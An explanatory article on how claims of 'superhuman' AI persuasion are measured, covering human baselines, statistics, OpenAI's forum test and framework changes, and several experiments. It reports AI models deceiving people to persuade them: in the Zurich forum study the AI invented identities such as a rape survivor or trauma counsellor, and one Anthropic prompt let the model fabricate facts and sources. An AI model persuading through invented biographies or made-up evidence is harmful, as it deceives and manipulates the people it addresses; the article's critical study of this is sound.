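# Human baselines and the meaning of "superhuman" AI persuasion

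## What a claim of superhuman persuasion compares

Superhuman persuasion is the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to change what people think or do more effectively than humans can. Research on the subject mostly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which persuade through written messages or text conversations. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as changing people's minds with reasons they can inspect and reject, and distinguishes it from manipulation, which works by deceit. Most experiments measure how much people's views or actions changed, without testing whether good reasons caused the change.

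On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI "to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might have "very strange outcomes". The post has since drawn more than four million views, and *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023) reported it as a warning. Altman did not specify which humans the AI would have to beat, or at what.

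By 2025 some news outlets were treating the forecast as fulfilled, or close to it. In May the Guardian published Davis (2025), *AI can be more persuasive than humans in debates, study finds*. Two days later the technology site eWeek covered the same experiment in Ticong (2025), *‘Fascinating and Terrifying’*, whose headline also said that AI wins 64% of online arguments. In July the psychology site PsyPost made the strongest claim, in Dolan (2025), *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*. The humans in that experiment were crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online.

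A year later, researchers tested AI against much stronger human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments, run by a team based largely at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The experts included professional canvassers and world championship debaters, as Techdirt noted in its headline, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026). Two commentators interpreted the results differently. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concluded that the leading models are, "on paper", superhuman at persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, put AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional. Both accept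 the numbers but doubt that the results carry over outside the laboratory. Much of their disagreement comes from what each thinks "superhuman" should be measured against.

### How a persuasion experiment works

The usual design resembles a drug trial. In the attitude experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, each persuadee (the person whose view the researchers measure) first rated a British policy proposal on scales from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned the persuadee to one of several AI or human persuaders, who tried to win them over to the proposal. Another group of persuadees, the control condition, chatted about a neutral, non-political topic instead. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and afterwards the persuadees rated the same proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether they had talked to a person or a machine.

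Suppose three groups of persuadees all start at an average rating of 50. The control group has a neutral chat and ends at 52, the group that talks to a human ends at 57, and the group that talks to an AI ends at 62. Researchers measure the persuasive effect by subtracting the control group's final average from each persuaded group's, so the human's effect is 5 percentage points (pp) and the AI's is 10. The full rises of 7 and 12 include some change that would have happened anyway, because people often answer a question a little differently the second time, after thinking about it or guessing what the researcher hopes to see. The control group's 2-point rise shows how large that change is.

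Random assignment makes the groups of persuadees comparable. If persuadees could choose their partner, those who picked the AI might be more curious or less attached to their opinions, and the AI would then seem more persuasive than it is. Random assignment spreads such people evenly across the groups, apart from small chance differences, and researchers correct for part of those differences by adjusting for each persuadee's starting attitude.

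Let *Y(p)* be the rating that a persuadee would give after talking to persuader *p*, and *Y(0)* the rating that the same persuadee would give after the neutral chat. The persuasive effect of *p* is the average of *Y(p) − Y(0)* over the whole audience. No persuadee can give both ratings, since nobody can both have the conversation and not have it. With random assignment, however, the control group's average is a fair estimate of what the persuaded group's average would have been without persuasion. The experiment yields only averages, so an effect of 10 pp could mean that everybody moved by 10 points, or that one persuadee in ten moved from one end of the scale to the other while the rest didn't move at all.

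### The control condition is not the human baseline

News reports often confuse two comparisons. Researchers compare the AI with a control condition to test whether it persuaded anybody, and with a human baseline, meaning humans or human-made material, to test whether it persuaded them better than people do. An experiment can include either comparison without the other.

Linch cites a well-known 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. The reduction was still there two months later. The experiment shows that an AI can shift beliefs reputed to be stubborn, but because no human persuader took part, it doesn't show whether a well-informed person with the same amount of time would have done as well. Linch notes that earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy belief had achieved much less. That is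 a reason to suspect the AI was unusually good, but it is a weak substitute for a human baseline, because the earlier attempts also differed in their audiences and methods.

A study doesn't need a control group to show whether the AI or the human did better. In the invented example, the AI's group ended 5 points above the human's group, regardless of the control group's result. But without the control group's 52, nobody could tell whether the human had persuaded at all. If the control group had ended at 60, the 57 in the human's group would mean that the conversation had backfired.

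The control condition can also involve AI. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the control was a neutral chat with ChatGPT-4o. Because both conditions involved a text conversation, an effect "against control" there is the effect of trying to persuade, not the effect of AI compared with no AI.

### Differences, ratios and odds

The two usual ways to compare an AI's effect with a human's are to take the difference or the ratio. If the AI's effect is 10 pp and the human's is 5 pp, the difference is 5 pp and the ratio is two. These measures can rank studies in opposite orders. If a second study finds effects of 3 pp for the AI and 1 pp for the human, the difference is only 2 pp, but the ratio is three. A reader who sees only "twice as persuasive" and "three times as persuasive" will think the second result is more alarming, even though the AI's effect in that study was less than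 a third as large as in the first.

Ratios also become unstable when the human effect is small. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave persuadees a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control condition, conversations with the AI raised donations by 21.3 pp of the bonus and conversations with professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pp. The difference is 14.7 pp, or about 15 pence per persuadee, and the ratio is a little over three. But the canvassers' estimate has a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 1.5 to 11.6 pp. If the AI's figure is held fixed, the ratio would be less than two if the true canvasser effect were at the top of that range and about fourteen if it were at the bottom. "More than three times as effective" correctly describes the estimates but sounds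 more precise than the data allow, and the difference in pence is the better guide to how much the AI and the canvassers differed.

Percentage changes in odds cause even more confusion. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment behind the 2025 headlines, in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. In some conditions, GPT-4 received demographic information about its opponent. Leaving aside debates in which the AI and the human were equally persuasive, GPT-4 with that information was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The paper also reports an 81.2% increase in the odds of greater agreement after the debate, which is the same finding in another form. Odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance of its opposite, and 64.4 divided by 35.6 is about 1.81, which is 81% above even odds of 1. Ticong reported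 the odds figure as the AI being "81% more likely" to shift opinions, but a rise from 50% to 64.4% makes the event only about 29% more likely.

The confidence interval is also wide here. The increase in the odds could be anywhere from 26% to 161%, which means the AI was more persuasive in 56% to 72% of the debates that had a winner. Neither the odds nor the 64% measures how far anyone's opinion moved. An AI that narrowly beat its human opponent in 64% of those debates would get the same result as one that won as often by a wide margin.

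### Superhuman at what, with whom, and under what conditions

A persuasive effect is never a property of the persuader alone. It depends on at least four things, and one can write it as a function of them:

*E*(persuader, audience, conditions, outcome)

A claim that an AI is superhuman means that *E* goes up when the first entry changes from a human to an AI. The comparison is fair only if the other three entries stay the same, and the conclusion holds only for the values they had. Chess is simpler because the board and the rules are the same everywhere. "Superhuman at persuasion" on its own is more like "superhuman at sport", which doesn't specify the sport or its rules.

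The audience matters because some people have little room or inclination to change their views. Hackenburg and colleagues found an AI advantage of 8.7 percentage points among persuadees with low starting agreement (at the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those with high starting agreement (at the 75th). This gap may partly be a ceiling effect, in which differences shrink near the top of a scale. The persuadees had also all volunteered for paid online surveys, and people who would never sign up for such a conversation may respond differently.

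Conditions include the medium, the time available, what the two parties know about each other and whether the persuadee is paying attention. These experiments took place in text, between strangers, with persuadees who were paid to read the replies. It is not always obvious what counts as a condition. For example, an AI can write several hundred words in the time a person needs to type a greeting. Researchers can treat that speed as part of the AI's skill and let the AI keep it, or treat it as a condition and make it equal for both sides. The choice matters because the AI did no better than debaters the researchers had coached when it was held to human speed and message length.

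Researchers define the outcome by choosing what to measure and when. An attitude rating straight after a conversation is one outcome, and the same rating months later is another. When the team contacted its persuadees again after five to ten months, the AI's advantage over human persuaders had fallen to 1.5 percentage points. Donations are a third outcome, and Linch objects that fractions of a pound are a poor guide to how people decide about larger gifts. The result still holds for the outcome measured, but the objection is a reason not to apply the word "superhuman" to an outcome that nobody has tested.

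Linch's notion of persuasion is much broader than what the experiments tested. It includes mass persuasion, building relationships, capturing attention and outright deception, as well as one-on-one argument. Someone who uses this broader definition can accept every figure from the text conversations and still rank AI below the typical professional at persuasion.

### Four standards

Even with the audience, conditions and outcome fixed, a claim of superhuman persuasion depends on which humans the AI must beat. Writers use four standards, but few say which one they mean.

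- **Average-person standard:** the AI's effect is larger than the average effect of ordinary members of the public.
- **Expert standard:** the AI's effect is larger than the average effect of a named expert group, such as canvassers or competitive debaters.
- **Best-person standard:** the AI's effect is larger than that of every individual human.
- **Different-in-kind standard:** the AI gets results that no human could get from the same persuadee in the same conditions, however talented or well prepared that human was.

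A more demanding variant of the best-person standard compares the AI with the human best suited to each persuadee. "The best persuader" ordinarily means the one person with the largest average effect over the whole audience, but people differ in whom they listen to. Suppose the audience is a farmer and a student. One human persuader moves the farmer by 20 points and the student not at all, and a second does the reverse, so each has an average effect of 10. An AI that moves each of them by 14 points meets the ordinary standard. It fails the more demanding one, because the humans would average 20 if each persuadee met the one best suited to them.

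This best-suited variant is closer to how persuasion often works, since patients listen to their own doctors and people take advice from friends. Hackenburg and colleagues list as a limitation that an advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. The standard experiment cannot easily test this, because random assignment is designed to break up any match between persuaders and the people they try to persuade.

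Some of these standards entail others. An AI that gets a result from every persuadee that no human could get also beats the best-suited human for each of them, so it meets the best-suited variant. It then also meets the best-person standard, because no single persuader can do better over the whole audience than a team that gives each persuadee the human best suited to persuade them. An AI that beats every individual also beats the average of any group, expert or otherwise. None of these entailments holds in reverse. For example, an AI could beat the average champion debater by a wide margin and still lose to the best one.

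This order has two exceptions. First, the expert standard entails the average-person standard only if the experts are at least as persuasive as the public under the test conditions, and a professional who works face to face may be less persuasive in a chat window. In the 2026 experiments, professional canvassers had an effect of 6.9 pp, and amateurs selected through a tournament had an effect of 7.2 pp. Those figures are too close to rank the two groups, but they show that professionals are not necessarily harder to beat than amateurs. Second, the different-in-kind standard entails the others only when it holds across the audience. An AI might persuade one person of something that no human could have, and do worse than an ordinary salesman with everybody else.

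The best-person and different-in-kind standards are also hard to test directly. Researchers can estimate the average persuasiveness of the public or a profession from a sample, but they cannot recruit every human, let alone every possible one. They therefore have to extrapolate any claim about the best persuader from how much the persuaders in a sample differ. People disagree about whether any AI could meet the different-in-kind standard at all.

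### Where published definitions fall

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, proposes four tiers of persuasive ability and calls them crude. The first is the median human. The second is the median professional "on-task", meaning salespeople making sales or diplomats negotiating. The third is peak human level, with a different person for each field: Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy, Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion, and Donald Trump on television and in tweets. The fourth, "genuinely superhuman", is an AI meaningfully better than these people in several important dimensions.

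The median-human tier corresponds roughly to the average-person standard, and the professional tier to the expert standard. The median and the average can differ if a few very gifted persuaders raise the average. The professional tier is harder to pass than it looks, because "on-task" requires the AI to match professionals at their actual work in its usual setting, and canvassers don't usually work by text chat with survey participants. Peak human level corresponds to the best-person standard, applied field by field. Linch's superhuman tier is somewhat higher, because it requires a meaningful margin in several fields at once. It still falls short of the different-in-kind standard, because a persuader could be clearly better than Clinton at what Clinton did without doing anything that an even more gifted human could not.

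Linch calls an AI "superhuman" only if it has surpassed the best people, alive or dead. PsyPost's headline applied the word to an AI that had out-argued crowdworkers. OpenAI has used a threshold between the two, the 95th percentile of users of an online debate forum. One in twenty of those users would still outperform an AI at that threshold.

Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, define something much stronger, which they call super-persuasion. The term covers persuasive abilities far beyond any human's and, in the extreme case, the ability to "reliably convince most humans of any viewpoint within a single conversation". The extreme case sets an absolute level of performance, with no human baseline. It puts the other terms of the function close to their limits: the audience is most of humanity, the time is one conversation, and the outcome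 is agreement with any viewpoint. Since no known human comes near this, an AI that managed it would in practice also meet the different-in-kind standard. But an AI could beat every human persuader by a wide margin, on every topic, and still fail to convince most people that they should give away their homes. Evidence that AI beats experts by a few points on a 100-point scale therefore has little direct bearing on super-persuasion in this extreme sense, even when the same word is used for both.

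### One AI, several headlines

Suppose an AI has a persuasive effect of 12 percentage points in an experiment, and the researchers could measure any human baseline they liked with the same audience, conditions and outcome. All figures in this example are invented.

| Human baseline | Its effect | AI minus human | AI divided by human | Headline it would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control condition only) | – | – | – | AI can change people's minds |
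| Average member of the public | 4 pp | +8 pp | 3.0 | AI three times as persuasive as humans |
| Average professional | 8 pp | +4 pp | 1.5 | AI out-persuades the professionals |
| Best individual persuader | 11 pp | +1 pp | 1.1 | AI edges past the best human |
| Best-suited human for each persuadee | 15 pp | −3 pp | 0.8 | People still more persuasive than AI |

Every row describes the same AI and the same conversations. All of the headlines are accurate, but readers would form very different ideas of what the AI can do depending on which one they read.

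The choice of human baseline also changes the comparison in real data, though over a narrower range. In their attitude experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of about 13 percentage points for AI, 4.7 for randomly recruited crowdworkers and 8.3 for elite debaters. The AI was therefore nearly three times as persuasive as the crowdworkers and about one and a half times as persuasive as the debaters.

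## Percentile rankings against users of a debate forum

Two widely quoted rankings of AI against human persuaders use the same human baseline, the users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit discussion forum with about four million members. Someone posts an opinion with the reasons for it, and other users try to change the poster's mind. In OpenAI's example, the poster thinks guests should take off their shoes by default, because shoes carry dirt and hosts find it awkward to ask. If a reply persuades the poster to revise the opinion, even in part, the poster awards its author a "delta", named after the mathematical symbol for change.

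The people who reply are an unusual baseline. They are unpaid, choose which posts to answer, and range from regulars with dozens of deltas to casual visitors who write two lines. Their replies therefore don't show how well an average member of the public would argue when trying hard, or how well a professional could argue.

The posters are also an unusual audience, because they have publicly invited strangers to change their minds. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) analysed about 3,000 of the forum's discussions. They warn that the forum's users select themselves for good-faith debate, and that the data contain few polarising political topics or non-Western issues. They add that a delta is a yes-or-no signal from one person. Some posters award it for a complete reversal and others for a single good point, while smaller shifts of opinion usually earn nothing. A delta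 rate therefore can't be converted into percentage points on an attitude scale.

### OpenAI's test

OpenAI used the forum to test new models and published the results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases. According to OpenAI (2024), staff collected posts from the forum along with "existing persuasive human responses", and prompted the model to write its own replies. Human raters then read a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded how persuasive the reply was, from 1 to 5. From 3,000 of these grades, OpenAI calculated how often a randomly chosen AI reply scored higher than a randomly chosen human one.

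The word "persuasive" leaves the strength of the baseline unclear. It could mean that the human replies had all earned deltas, which only a small minority do, or just that they were attempts to persuade. A high score against ordinary comments would be much less impressive.

In the first version of OpenAI's *o1 system card*, from September 2024, GPT-3.5 scored 50.2, o1-mini just under 70, GPT-4o 78.1 and the release version of o1-preview 81.8. By December, OpenAI put GPT-4o, o1-mini, o1-preview and the full o1 at roughly 80 to 90. In January 2025, the *o3-mini System Card* placed o3-mini in the same range.

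These scores were not very stable. Later reports gave GPT-3.5 a score of 38, well below the 50.2 in OpenAI's earlier chart, and o1-mini gained about ten points or more between September and December. OpenAI explained that the December results included a newer version of GPT-4o and the final version of o1-preview, but that doesn't account for o1-mini's gain. The scores may have depended on the choice of raters or human replies as well as on the quality of the models.

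OpenAI reserved the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for scores above the 95th percentile, and no model scored that high. The company rated the persuasion risk of o1 and o3-mini as "Medium", reasoning that they wrote roughly as persuasively as people do but did not outperform top human writers.

### Why the score is not a percentile of people

OpenAI scored its models' persuasiveness by probability of superiority, the chance that a random AI reply gets a higher rating than a random human reply. It called this score a percentile relative to humans, which encouraged readers to see it as a ranking of people. An article reposted by the Kowatek blog, for example, had the headline *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*. But the score compares single replies, and a single reply is a poor guide to how good its writer is.

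A simple model with invented figures shows how far apart the two measures can be. In this model, the quality of a reply is the writer's skill plus luck. Luck is everything that makes one reply do better or worse than the writer's average, including an awkward topic or a strict rater. Skill and luck both follow a bell curve. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is 0.5 for skill between people and 1 for luck between single replies.

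Now take a writer who is two standard deviations above the average in skill. That puts the writer at about the 98th percentile of people, and the calculation of the score goes as follows:

1. The writer's skill is 2 × 0.5 = 1 above the average, so the writer's replies average 1, with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1.
2. Random human replies average 0. Their variance is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25, because both the writer and the luck differ from reply to reply.
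3. The difference between one of the writer's replies and a random reply therefore averages 1. Its variance is 1 + 1.25 = 2.25, which makes its standard deviation 1.5.
4. The chance that this difference is above zero is Φ(1/1.5), where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The result is about 0.75.

A writer better than 98% of people would score only 75 on OpenAI's measure, because chance determines the outcome of many individual comparisons.

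More generally, the score is Φ(*d* / √(*s*² + 2)), where *d* is the writer's advantage over the average person and *s* is the standard deviation of skill between people (the between-persuader spread). The table gives the score for three values of *s*.

| Spread in skill (*s*) | Score of a person at the 98th percentile | People who would score at least 85 | People who would score at least 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
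| 0.25 | 64 | about 1 in 760 million | nobody |
| 0.5 | 75 | about 1 in 1,100 | about 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1 | 88 | about 1 in 28 | about 1 in 460 |

The smallest fractions in the table may be inaccurate, since real skill may not follow a bell curve so far from the average. Still, with a spread of 0.5, an AI that scored 85 would be a better persuader than all but about one person in 1,100, assuming its replies vary as much as a human writer's. OpenAI's conclusion that o1 did not outperform top human writers may be true, but it doesn't follow from a score between 80 and 90. To test it, OpenAI would have had to score individual writers on many replies each.

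The 95 line has the opposite problem. With a spread of 0.5, only one or two of the forum's four million members would reach it, and with a spread of 0.25 no human would. An AI could then be more persuasive than every person alive and still fall short of "clear superhuman performance". With a spread of 1, thousands of members would reach the line, and an AI that just reached it would not meet the best-person standard. The meaning of the line therefore depends on how much people differ in skill, which the test did not measure. Later experiments with debaters and canvassers estimated the effects of individual persuaders.

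The five-point scale could lower the highest possible score further, because no reply can beat one that has a 5. If one human reply in fifteen got a 5 and ties didn't count as wins, an AI that always got a 5 would score about 93. The system cards do not specify how OpenAI treated ties.

### What became of the test

The 95 line was in use for only a few months. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* of 25 February 2025 again gave scores between 80 and 90, but added that OpenAI was reconsidering its approach to persuasion. OpenAI argued that real-world risk also depends on how content is personalised, distributed and presented over time, and that the influence operations it had detected often relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance. Its *GPT-4.5 System Card*, published two days later, omitted the forum test. The two remaining persuasion tests were games in which one AI tries to get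 another to donate money or say a codeword, and neither has a human baseline.

OpenAI then removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, its process for tracking severe risks from its models. The original version had tracked persuasion as one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats, and had rated the risk in each from "low" to "critical". A model with critical persuasion would be able to "convince almost anyone" to act against their natural interest, which is close to the super-persuasion that Dassanayake and colleagues describe. OpenAI also worried about much weaker models, because a model only as persuasive as a human could make persuasive text almost free to produce.

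On 15 April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* removed persuasion from the framework. The company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The new framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. In the announcement, OpenAI did not say which of these conditions persuasion failed.

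One critic told Fortune (2025) that the downgrade was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher, speaking anonymously to the same magazine, found it reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer risk than help with a chemical or biological attack. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even included persuasion in its new "research categories", which cover risks that don't yet qualify for tracking. The difficulty of testing is a fair reason to drop a poor measure such as the forum score, but a weaker reason to drop the whole category, since a research category would have been a natural place to look for a better measure.

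OpenAI has partly returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" among four systemic risks and sets three tiers of capability for each of the others, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The tracked categories in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Neither document sets a new threshold for superhuman persuasion to replace the 95th-percentile one.

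### The Zurich field experiment

While OpenAI was asking raters to grade replies, a University of Zurich team was posting AI replies on the forum itself without telling users that an AI had written them. *Can AI Change Your View?* reports that the team's accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. The team discarded posts that later disappeared, which left 478.

Software filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI received only the post. In the personalised condition, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as guessed by another model from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the team used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The AI wrote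 16 drafts for each post, a second AI picked one through a knockout tournament, and a member of the team checked it for harmful content. The comment went up after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

| Commenter | Share of comments that earned a delta | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 0.18 | 99th | 98th |
| Generic AI | 0.17 | 98th | 96th |
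| Community-aligned AI | 0.09 | 88th | 75th |
| Forum users (human baseline) | 0.03 | – | – |

The personalised and generic results are too close to show that personal details helped. The model trained to write like the forum's successful commenters earned deltas at about half the rate of the other two, though still at about three times the human rate.

Unlike OpenAI's score, these percentiles rank people. The team calculated the share of each user's comments that earned a delta, then found where the AI would fall among those rates. The label "all users" is slightly misleading, because the ranking includes only people who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The comparison with experts is more informative than the one with "all users", because it leaves out casual commenters.

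### How fair the comparison was

The team randomised which kind of AI answered a post, but not whether an AI or a human did. The experiment can therefore support causal conclusions about differences between the three AI conditions, but its comparison with humans is observational. Human users choose their posts, and they may prefer topics they feel strongly about to posters who are ready to change their minds. They can also answer posts about recent events, which the AI's filter removed. The team did check whether replying early gave the AI an advantage, and the results held after it adjusted for the time between a post and a comment.

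More than half of the posts were discarded, and posters who delete their posts may be less likely to award deltas. If the human rate includes comments on such posts, leaving them out for the AI makes the AI look better. But this can't explain the whole gap. With groups of about equal size, the three AI conditions earned around 70 deltas in total. Even if every discarded post counted as a failure, the AI's rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate.

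Deciding what counts as a human attempt to persuade is also hard. The team counted only comments that reply directly to the post, since the forum's rules require these to challenge some part of the poster's view. It credited a comment with a delta if the poster awarded one anywhere in the discussion below it. These choices are sensible, but they treat a careless one-line objection as equal to a long and careful argument. Each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts, so a difference in effort probably explains some of the gap between 0.03 and 0.18. The expert ranking reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because experienced users also write casual comments.

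The AI could also invent personal experiences. In some comments, it posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. An honest human can't pick whichever biography suits the argument, so part of the AI's advantage may have come from deceiving the posters. Human users can lie too, but nobody knows how often they do. The team didn't report a separate delta rate for comments with invented identities, so it is impossible to tell how much those comments contributed.

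These inventions were a large part of the scandal that followed. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers told the community about it in April 2025, after it ended, as they had planned. The forum's moderators objected that the team had experimented on people without their consent, and after the protests the researchers decided not to publish. Their results survive in a short abstract, which they wrote while the experiment was running. It omits several details that matter for the comparison, such as whether the human baseline included comments on deleted posts.

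### Rated quality and acknowledged changes of mind

OpenAI's raters judged whether a reply was persuasive, but they did not have to hold the opinion it argued against, so they could rate an argument highly even if it would not have changed the poster's mind. The Zurich experiment gives better evidence of persuasion because the posters themselves judged the replies, and awarding a delta meant publicly admitting that their view had changed. OpenAI's design has the advantage that raters graded human and AI replies on the same scale, so neither side could gain by choosing its audience.

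The two measures may also reward different kinds of writing. Freeborn and colleagues found that replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to earn deltas, while those that challenged the poster's assumptions were less likely to. Replies that appealed to logic and evidence were slightly less likely to succeed. These are correlations, and posters who are hard to convince may attract more rebuttals. But OpenAI described its test as a measure of "argumentative reasoning". If its grading rubric rewarded forceful rebuttals, the highest-rated replies may not have been the most likely to change a poster's mind.

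The rankings themselves are not comparable either, as applying OpenAI's formula to Zurich's results shows. If one personalised AI comment and one human comment are drawn at random, they tie about 80% of the time, nearly always because neither earned a delta. In 17.5% of draws only the AI comment has a delta, and in 2.2% only the human comment does. Counting each tie as half a win gives the AI a score of about 58, far below OpenAI's threshold of 95, even though the same AI ranked at the 99th percentile of regular users.

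## Comparisons with written messages and campaign material

A reply on a debate forum may have taken two minutes to write. Researchers can give the human side a better chance by asking people to write the most persuasive message they can, or by using an existing campaign advertisement. Persuadees then read or watch the finished material. The people who made it don't interact with the persuadees, so they don't have to type quickly, but they can't answer objections.

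The strength of such a baseline depends on who made the material, what they stood to gain from making it well, and how it was selected. If a researcher tests twenty messages by ordinary writers and keeps only the best, that message may be harder to beat than a typical message by a professional.

### Messages written for experiments

In April 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Its human writers were study participants, not experts in persuasion. Anthropic assigned three of them to each of 56 claims, mostly on subjects where few people have fixed opinions, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Each participant wrote about 250 words defending the claim, and Anthropic offered a bonus to the most persuasive author. It did not select the best arguments, so the human baseline was the average work of amateurs with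 an incentive to persuade.

Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and then rated it again. The human arguments produced the largest average shift, followed by those of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic concluded that the model was roughly as persuasive as humans. However, a non-significant difference could also mean that the study was too small to detect a real one. The model's score was also an average over four prompts. The most persuasive prompt allowed the model to make up facts and sources, so a persuader willing to lie would probably have done better than the average suggests.

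Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found two further problems with Anthropic's comparison. Participants who read human arguments were much more likely than those who read AI arguments to have taken part more than once. Anthropic also compared averages across all claims instead of comparing human and AI arguments claim by claim. If the readers of one kind of argument happened to see more of the claims on which people change their minds easily, that kind would look more persuasive than it was.

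*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger baseline of ten messages, one for each of ten American policy issues. Researchers had written them, presumably with no prize to win, for an earlier experiment in which they proved persuasive. For comparison, 24 language models wrote 720 messages of about 200 words each. The models ranged from tiny ones to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two of the most advanced models of early 2024. Nearly 26,000 American adults read one message or none and then rated the policy from 0 to 100.

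A message from an average-sized model had a persuasive effect of 5.8 percentage points. None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human messages, but the comparison favored the human messages because they had already passed a test, while the researchers used the models' messages without any such selection.

The comparison was also imprecise. Only about 1,300 persuadees read a human message, and the ten messages are a small sample of what researchers can write. Even messages by the same model on the same issue varied in their effects, with a standard deviation of 3.4 pp. If human messages vary as much, using only ten adds a standard error of 3.4/√10, or about 1.1 pp, to the usual uncertainty from sampling persuadees. A test of this size could easily miss a 2 pp advantage for a model over the researchers' writing in general.

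The best predictor of a model's persuasiveness was whether its messages were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the intended side. Messages from the two most advanced models met all three conditions every time. The large differences in persuasiveness between single messages show that a gifted writer had some room to stand out even in 200 words.

### GPT-4 against political consultants

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used messages by eight people recruited from American political consulting firms, all with experience in messaging strategy. They wrote 18 messages of under 200 words, three for and three against each of three polarised positions. The researchers asked them to try their best and gave GPT-4 a similar instruction. The paper mentions no bonus for persuasive work. The researchers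 recruited consultants until they had enough messages, and did not test the messages first to select the best.

The 4,955 persuadees, about half Republicans and half Democrats, gave their opinions in late 2023. GPT-4 beat the consultants by 3.0 percentage points when both argued for a position and by 2.4 points when both argued against it, but the advantage came almost entirely from one side of politics.

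| Message | Political leaning | GPT-4 minus consultants |
|---|---|---|
| US elections are rigged | Right | +4.1 pp |
| Deportations are a good solution | Right | +3.4 pp |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | Right | +6.3 pp |
| US elections are not rigged | Left | +0.9 pp |
| Deportations are not a good solution | Left | −0.1 pp |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | Left | +1.5 pp |

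The differences on the three right-leaning messages are statistically significant, although the one on deportations is no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests. None of the differences on the left-leaning messages is significant.

All eight consultants were Democrats, because the team had trouble recruiting conservatives. They were therefore arguing against their own party when they wrote the right-leaning messages. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the consultants had put less effort into these messages and found them about as long as the others. But length is a weak measure of effort, and people may argue less well for a view they reject. The left-leaning messages give a fairer comparison with experts, and on those GPT-4 and the consultants performed about equally well.

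Even that comparison may underrate the consultants, because professionals more often write slogans, speeches and debate rebuttals than messages of eight to twelve sentences, and they may work in groups for weeks or months. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could match individual consultants at a short writing task, but this doesn't establish that it could match a campaign team.

### Chatbots against campaign videos

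Written messages don't use an AI's ability to respond to the person it is talking to. Chen and colleagues instead let the AI hold a conversation in their *Framework* paper and compared it with videos made by people. A single experiment randomly assigned persuadees to the chatbot, the video or a control condition.

The first experiment, with 5,198 participants, was about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges offer residents. The human message was a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. The team chose this video because it had a large effect in earlier research. They also tried to make the chatbot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, persuasive by basing its prompt on training materials from experiments with persuasive conversations, including door-to-door canvassing.

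The chatbot and the video each raised support for the policy by about 13 pp. Support here means the share of persuadees who support a policy, not a position on a 0–100 scale. About 5 pp of the increase remained for both five weeks later, and the team could not distinguish between their effects at either point.

Since real advertisements are rarely three minutes long, the second experiment used campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. It tested the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 5,267 persuadees on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Across the three issues, the chatbot and the ads differed by about 0.1 pp, with a margin of error of about 2 pp. Unlike the result of Anthropic's test, this estimate is precise enough to call a tie. On the full five-point scale, the ads did better by a small but statistically significant 0.06 points.

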